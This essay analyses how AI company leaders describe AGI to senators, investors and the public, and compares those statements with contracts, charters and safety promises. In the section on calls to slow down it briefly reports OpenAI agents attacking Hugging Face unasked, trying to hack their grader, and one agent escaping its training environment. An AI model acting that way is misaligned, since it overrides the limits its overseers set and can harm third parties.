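Sam Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing largely about staying ahead of China in AI. He said it would be disastrous for the United States to require government approval before companies could release powerful AI. He still supported some regulation, but said he had become more afraid that it would go too far.

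Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a programmer, accuses Altman of giving the same committee opposite testimony depending on his market share, and says that "the only variable that ever moves is the money". The hearings were actually before different committees and on different subjects, which explains some of the change in emphasis. But he did change his position on licensing, because a licence that an agency can refuse is very close to the prior approval he later opposed.

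Altman's reasons for changing his position are harder to establish. He says he had learned more about the harm regulation can do. His critics would say that licences suited OpenAI when it was well ahead, because they would have held back new competitors, and that approvals would have delayed its products once rivals had caught up. Both explanations fit his testimony, so we can't tell from it which is right.

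A policy that would hurt OpenAI is a better test of the idea that Altman supports only rules that help the company. In June 2026, he and Pachocki called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, which doesn't fit neatly with that idea. But it's easy to support an organization that doesn't exist yet, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt OpenAI much less than one it undertook alone.

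Altman also described the scale of the change more mildly to senators than to readers of his blog. At the 2025 hearing, he told senators that AI would be at least as big as the internet, and maybe bigger. A month later, he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. The two descriptions are compatible, because "maybe bigger" has no upper limit. But a senator preparing for another internet would worry about privacy and competition, while one preparing for superintelligence might worry about whether people could stay in control.

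### AGI in documents for investors

Companies listed in the United States file annual reports, quarterly reports and news announcements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) found 29 companies that had used AGI-related language in SEC filings since January 2023. Of these, 21 first did so after June 2025. Fourteen described AGI as an opportunity or part of their strategy, and six described it as a risk.

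Jack Caporal, who wrote up the results, says the count covers filings up to 14 October 2026 and uses five search terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". A mention counts only if the company is discussing its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. The number of companies with such mentions rose from two in the second quarter of 2025 to eleven a year later.

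The Motley Fool sells investment advice, so it benefits if investors think they need to follow AGI. Its numbers are still useful because anyone can check them against the filings. The choice of search terms matters more than this incentive. Three of the five are forms of "superintelligence", which Meta and others adopted in 2025, so some of the increase may come from companies changing their vocabulary. A company that used only Amodei's term, "powerful AI", wouldn't be counted.

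The ratio of 14 to 6 also depends on the kind of document. Twenty of the 29 companies used the language only in 8-K press releases or in documents for selling shares, where companies usually promote themselves. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that around two-thirds of more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI in general were overwhelmingly positive. Earnings calls, on which executives talk to investors, are more positive still. A *Financial Times* analysis, published in The Irish Times as *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025), found that 87% of the calls in which large American companies mentioned AI were wholly positive, while the companies' SEC filings were more cautious.

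Some of the mentions only repeat another company's wording. Amazon and the chipmaker AMD each filed a press release that included OpenAI's standard description of its mission. AGI is still very rare in annual reports. Of 515 large companies, 437 mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used any of the five terms.

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first three months of the year, says the company has invested in "generative AI and superintelligence" to recommend content, improve its advertising tools and develop new products, among other things. It also lists risks such as misinformation, discrimination and copyright claims, and warns that the AI strategy may not succeed "in the foreseeable future, or at all". When Meta (2026) announced its annual results in January, Zuckerberg said he was looking forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for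 people around the world in 2026".

The warning is consistent with Zuckerberg's statement, since he said only that he looked forward to advancing superintelligence, and people can look forward to something that might fail. The warning also isn't evidence of private doubts, because lawyers write such sentences for any large and risky investment. Meta's report uses almost exactly the same sentence about its virtual-reality division. Meta's investors learn more from the $237.67 billion in contracts that it says it can't cancel, most of them for computing capacity and other infrastructure.

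SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, is also on The Motley Fool's list. The glossary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, defines "frontier model" and a catapult on the Moon, but not AGI or superintelligence. It defines "AI" as technology that lets machines "comprehend reality", show creativity and act with growing autonomy, which many people would take as a description of AGI. Counting particular words can therefore miss a company's largest claims.

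A prospectus has to attract buyers and warn them about risks. SpaceX says in its glossary that it expects to start putting AI computing satellites into orbit as early as 2028. In an earlier filing, it warned that the plan relied on unproven technologies. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports this warning and calls it far more cautious than Musk's public statements.

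Nvidia seems to be the clearest case of a company telling investors less about AGI than its chief executive tells everyone else. Huang said in March that he thought AGI had been achieved, and he announced on 6 September that it had arrived. Nvidia has not mentioned AGI in any of its 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023. It published two of the quarterly reports after his March remark, but the latest came out in August, before the September announcement. Huang may not have meant his claim as a fact that affects the value of Nvidia's shares.

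### How a hedged remark becomes a declaration

Huang's March comment came in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked what it would take for AI to build and run a billion-dollar company on its own. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." In this exchange, AGI meant AI that could build and run such a company. An AI could conceivably make a billion dollars from one very popular app and still be unable to do a small shop's accounts.

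InvestorPlace's *What Anthropic’s Latest Model Signals for Investors* (2026) quoted Huang accurately and mentioned the question he was answering. But it had already defined AGI as technology that can understand, learn and perform at a human level, and it presented his answer as a sign that this "fantasy" might be coming true. It then promised readers a three-part investment strategy. It also counted the "Arm AGI CPU", a new processor from the chip designer Arm, as an AGI development because of its name, although it is a chip for data centres.

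In its coverage of the September announcement, finanzen.at's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived. Here's How to Invest* (2026) put the claim and investment advice in the same headline. The article said OpenAI boasted that humanity had "entered the AGI era", but left out Brockman's comment that AGI was a fuzzy concept. Below the article, the website listed the share price of a company named AGI Inc.

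Careful journalists drop qualifications too. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but Goldman's quotation stops before that phrase. She also lists a 2024 tweet in which Altman said OpenAI had "AGI achieved internally". He had posted much the same thing on Reddit in 2023, then added that he was joking.

Speakers know that a qualification is easy to lose, because it usually comes in a separate phrase and a headline has room for only one. Brockman hedged for most of his answer but ended with a phrase short enough for a headline, and Axios used it. A leader who wanted to keep the caution could put it in the same short sentence as the claim, for example by saying "Astra is AGI if you only count desk work".

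### What the public wants

The public often hears several of these versions of AGI, and surveys suggest that people are much less enthusiastic than the companies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, published in April 2025, 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. The question was about AI in general, so it doesn't show what people understand by AGI.

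Tegmark's Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

The institute wanted this result, and the wording probably helped. Few people would reject the condition "until it is proven safe" for any product, and the 64% combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban. These two groups would disagree as soon as a company claimed to have the proof. Still, the 5% is so low that different wording probably wouldn't make it a majority.

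*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how headlines about AI affect people's opinions. The headlines were about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

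This is evidence against the claim that talk of AGI makes the public forget the workers and communities that AI already affects. But reading a few headlines isn't the same as hearing a message for years. The experiments also measured what ordinary people worry about, whereas AI Now's complaint was mostly about governments.

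## What companies say about AGI and what they have done

Companies risk very little by telling senators or shareholders that AGI is coming. But from 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft in which a great deal of money depended on AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to put safety ahead of their commercial interests in certain circumstances. How they acted when those terms and promises became expensive is better evidence of what they believe than their speeches.

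### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing. It said that building a product would mean changing its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. Under the arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from the 2019 announcement to its end.

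The 2019 deal suited OpenAI, a nonprofit that wanted AGI to benefit everyone, because OpenAI could take Microsoft's money without selling AGI to the company. Microsoft got rights to everything short of AGI, which at the time probably looked like all it would ever be offered. The terms later changed several times.

| Date | What AGI would have changed | Who gained from this version |
| --- | --- | --- |
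| 2019 | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights | OpenAI, which raised money and kept AGI for itself |
| 2023 (reported) | The same, but only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft and the other early investors |
| October 2025 | If a panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights | Both, though Microsoft got the better terms on AGI itself |
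| February 2026 | The same | Mainly Microsoft, which kept its terms when Amazon became an investor |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Both: OpenAI can sell through any cloud company, and its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on AGI |

The $100 billion figure comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors, which The Information reported on in December 2024. It is a very odd definition of AGI, since a company could in theory reach it with an excellent advertising system alone, but it makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' earnings, and $100 billion was roughly the total they were entitled to. The threshold meant that Microsoft couldn't lose access to the technology before it had earned enough to cover those payments.

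*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to be worried that it would declare this too early. This is hard to reconcile with a profit threshold of $100 billion. OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profit, not to have earned it already, so perhaps OpenAI could still judge for itself whether they met the threshold.

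OpenAI could still declare AGI under the terms it announced that October (OpenAI, 2025), but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first. It would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI itself, and its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. In return, OpenAI could complete a corporate restructuring and receive money that other investors had promised on the condition that it restructure.

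An expert panel would not necessarily have been more scientific than a profit target. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say who would be on the panel or which definition of AGI they would use. The panel would also have been settling a commercial dispute, because confirming AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI, which the public still didn't know, or the process for confirming that AGI had been achieved. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Amazon announced a planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI that month, so Microsoft had good reason to want the reassurance.

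Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and its licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and Foley both conclude that this ended the AGI clause, though the announcement doesn't mention AGI.

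OpenAI said that simpler terms gave both companies flexibility and certainty. A critic could reply that AGI had become a bargaining chip, with a meaning that depended on who needed what that year, and that seems a fair description of the versions after 2019. But OpenAI didn't necessarily use the word opportunistically. It never declared AGI, even though doing so could have freed it from sharing revenue. Then again, Microsoft might have fought such a declaration, and OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. When Brockman welcomed people to the "AGI era" in September 2026, a declaration no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. He may have felt freer to speak for that reason, or Astra may have impressed him more than earlier models had.

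### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

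The five principles that Altman published on 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, do not repeat this promise. They are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The nearest equivalent is a prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It sets no condition that would trigger this cooperation, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to give up its own project.

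OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the old promise, since the Charter is still on its website. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't explain how the new principles relate to the old promise. As a reason for loosening rules in general, he cited OpenAI's past worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, which he now considers misplaced. OpenAI learned from that experience to release systems in stages and see what happened.

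OpenAI has broken the promise only if another developer has met the condition. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it describes itself as a company founded on safety and Amodei has said that AI may soon build its own successor. OpenAI has kept competing with it. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic doesn't share its values or has less than a 50% chance of success, and the Charter doesn't provide for anyone else to judge. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the promise may never apply, because no other developer can now reach it first.

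In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Nolan explains that the new company can issue ordinary shares, which OpenAI needed in order to raise billions of dollars for data centres. Several nonprofits had campaigned against the change, arguing that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety and that profits meant for charity would go to investors and employees.

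OpenAI answered that the Foundation would spend $25 billion on projects such as curing diseases and preparing society for AI. Delaware's attorney general did not object to the plan. California's attorney general said he would not oppose it in court and had won concessions, including that OpenAI would prioritise safety. The critics lost, but the concessions suggest that officials took some of their concerns seriously.

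Another complaint is about the mission OpenAI states in its tax filings, as American nonprofits must. Earlier filings referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to reports in early 2026, the filing for 2024 gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without mentioning safety or financial return. The new wording is nearly the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI didn't invent it to suit its investors. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more significant, because OpenAI was then negotiating a structure in which investors' returns would matter more.

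### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024, he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, alleging that they had "stole[n] a charity" by adding a for-profit arm. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's lawyers answered that a nonprofit board still ran the company and that its mission hadn't changed. They also said Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it.

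On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it immediately. California allows three years to sue over misuse of charitable assets and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that Musk had known about the conduct by 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jurors therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the original mission.

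Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk does run a competitor, but the finding that he sued too late doesn't establish his motive. Musk said the two men had unquestionably enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that only the date was in doubt, but the jury made no such finding. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

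### Anthropic's reason for building AI, and its promise to pause

Anthropic's leaders build AI even though they say it could be catastrophic. Amodei (2026) explains why in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it, both in its own work and at other companies. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

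Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others, but also makes the whole field move faster by staying ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing its rivals to superintelligence as well as to better safety, and that its best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

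The story about new employees is a plausible account of how the influence could work, but it doesn't show that the influence outweighs the acceleration. To know that, we would need to know how fast and how carefully other companies would have moved if Anthropic didn't exist, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic's most concrete promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures hadn't kept up with them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace.

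That argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 too. It gave up the promise as competition grew and a pause became more likely to be necessary, which is when the promise would have started to matter. The new promise applies only to a company with a significant lead, and Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it would rarely oblige anyone to stop.

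Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out. A written policy with tests and thresholds was supposed to solve that problem, because people are bad at noticing when they should give up something they have worked on for years.

### Calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had started to speed up AI research. The other was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

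He proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, agreeing on limits between companies and governments in democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz writes that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

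In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers had no use for the extra time. He compares studying the models of that time to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. This is a reasonable explanation for changing his mind, though researchers could have used extra time in 2023 to improve tests, security and laws.

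OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI later said that the temporary pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". By the end of the autumn, Epoch AI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

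On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei also set out principles for a law covering frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training or release of a dangerous model. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Amodei gave no figures for the abilities that would trigger a block and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

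A six-week delay is substantial compared with the gap between companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would halve its lead. But the delay is small compared with the recent acceleration, if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at its old pace. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the delay affects only one stage of one model.

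Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move or hire more than 100 others. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is a more accurate description of what outsiders can rely on, given that Anthropic changed its policy in February.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman argued that people might not be able to control AI they couldn't understand, even if it did exactly what they wanted.

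The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-eight probability would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and has decided to publish its own scores even though they are commercially sensitive.

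It isn't obvious how this could limit AI relative to people. Someone who understands a detective story perfectly well would still be bad at assigning a probability to every next word. Perplexity also describes the model alone. A better harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model or its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its systems much more capable.

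Altman and Brockman said that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

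Altman partly anticipated this in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), where he called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. That is a fair defence of a first proposal. But OpenAI had just published its own scores, so it could have named a score that its next model would not exceed until other companies had responded. Without a number, the proposal doesn't yet require OpenAI to do anything differently.

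OpenAI says it wants shared rules because it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals are equally careful. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Anthropic cited the same problem as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, so if both companies mean what they say, they should want a law that binds them both.

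### Belief, hype or influence over the rules

People explain this conduct in three main ways. The leaders may sincerely believe that AGI is near and very important. They may be exaggerating to attract customers and investors. Or they may be trying to get rules that suit them. These explanations overlap but predict different things.

Companies that sincerely believe what they say about AGI would likely make real sacrifices for safety and tell every audience much the same thing. Companies that are only selling something would likely make their biggest claims around launches and share sales, keep them vague, and drop any safety promise that starts to cost money. Companies that want to shape regulation would likely ask for rules that they can meet more easily than their rivals, and resist rules that would expose them to lawsuits or strict local laws.

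| Conduct | Sincere belief | Commercial hype | Influence over rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2019 deal, which would have cut off Microsoft at AGI | Fits well | Possible, as a show of confidence | Irrelevant |
| Announcing an "AGI era" without defining AGI | Possible | Fits well | Irrelevant |
| Dropping the promise to pause alone (Anthropic) | Possible, if pausing alone does no good | Fits well | Possible, as a reason for laws instead |
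| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Fits well | Poor fit, except to protect OpenAI's reputation | Possible |
| Asking Congress to preserve liability and stricter state laws (Amodei) | Fits well | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Proposing limits without a number (OpenAI) | Possible | Possible | Fits well |

Of the companies' conduct, Amodei's position on state laws and liability comes closest to fitting only one explanation. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it shouldn't protect AI companies from liability. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for one mild federal law that overrides state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complies. It's hard to see how Amodei's terms help Anthropic commercially, except by improving its reputation. But asking for them carries little risk if Congress is unlikely to agree, so it would be stronger evidence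 if Anthropic kept supporting them when a real bill was close to passing.

Critics of Anthropic's proposals have a better case on other points. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants frontier developers to publish risk reports at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. His argument is weaker for most startups because the proposed law exempts smaller companies, though it would still apply to any startup that reached the frontier.

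Anthropic already follows the safety practices it wants the law to require. This fits the theory that companies are trying to shape regulation, but it fits sincere belief equally well, because a company that believed in the practices would also adopt them first and then ask for a law requiring them. The same is true of Altman's change of position on licences between 2023 and 2025, which fits both explanations.

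The talk of an "AGI era" at Astra's launch came without a definition, which best fits the commercial explanation. Someone who believed the most important invention in history had arrived would presumably want to say exactly what it was. But Brockman also told reporters that the idea was fuzzy, which someone interested only in sales would have had little reason to do.

OpenAI's September pause and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra are the best evidence that it will make sacrifices, but they are weaker evidence that it believes in AGI. A company that thought AI was an ordinary technology might have done the same, just as a carmaker will recall a car with faulty brakes. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins by their own models, so there was a serious risk of lawsuits and new laws.

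It isn't clear that delaying the training of its latest AI model hurt Anthropic. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading doesn't show why investors bought the shares, and Amodei couldn't have known how they would react. But investors may well take a warning that a company's technology is dangerously powerful as good news about its future profits. If so, announcing a delay can raise the share price even when the delay slows the company down.

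All three explanations can be true at once, and belief can lead to the other two. Someone who thinks AGI will transform the world, and that other people will build it anyway, has a reason to want their own company to build it first. That takes a great deal of money, so they need to make claims that excite investors. They also have a reason to want influence over the rules, because they think they understand the danger better than legislators do. Such a person could do nearly everything in the table and feel consistent.

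The researchers who objected to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra may disagree about AGI with the staff who sell OpenAI's products, and what the company does depends on who wins each argument. Such disagreements may explain some of the inconsistency better than any theory about what Altman privately thinks.

We learn most about companies' sincerity when their stated beliefs conflict with their commercial interests. The record in those cases is mixed. OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold, but it hasn't explained what became of its promise to stop competing. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, then nine months later delayed a model when its policy probably didn't require it to. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. A longer delay would be better evidence of sincerity than the first six weeks, especially if a rival released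 a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic's shares fell.
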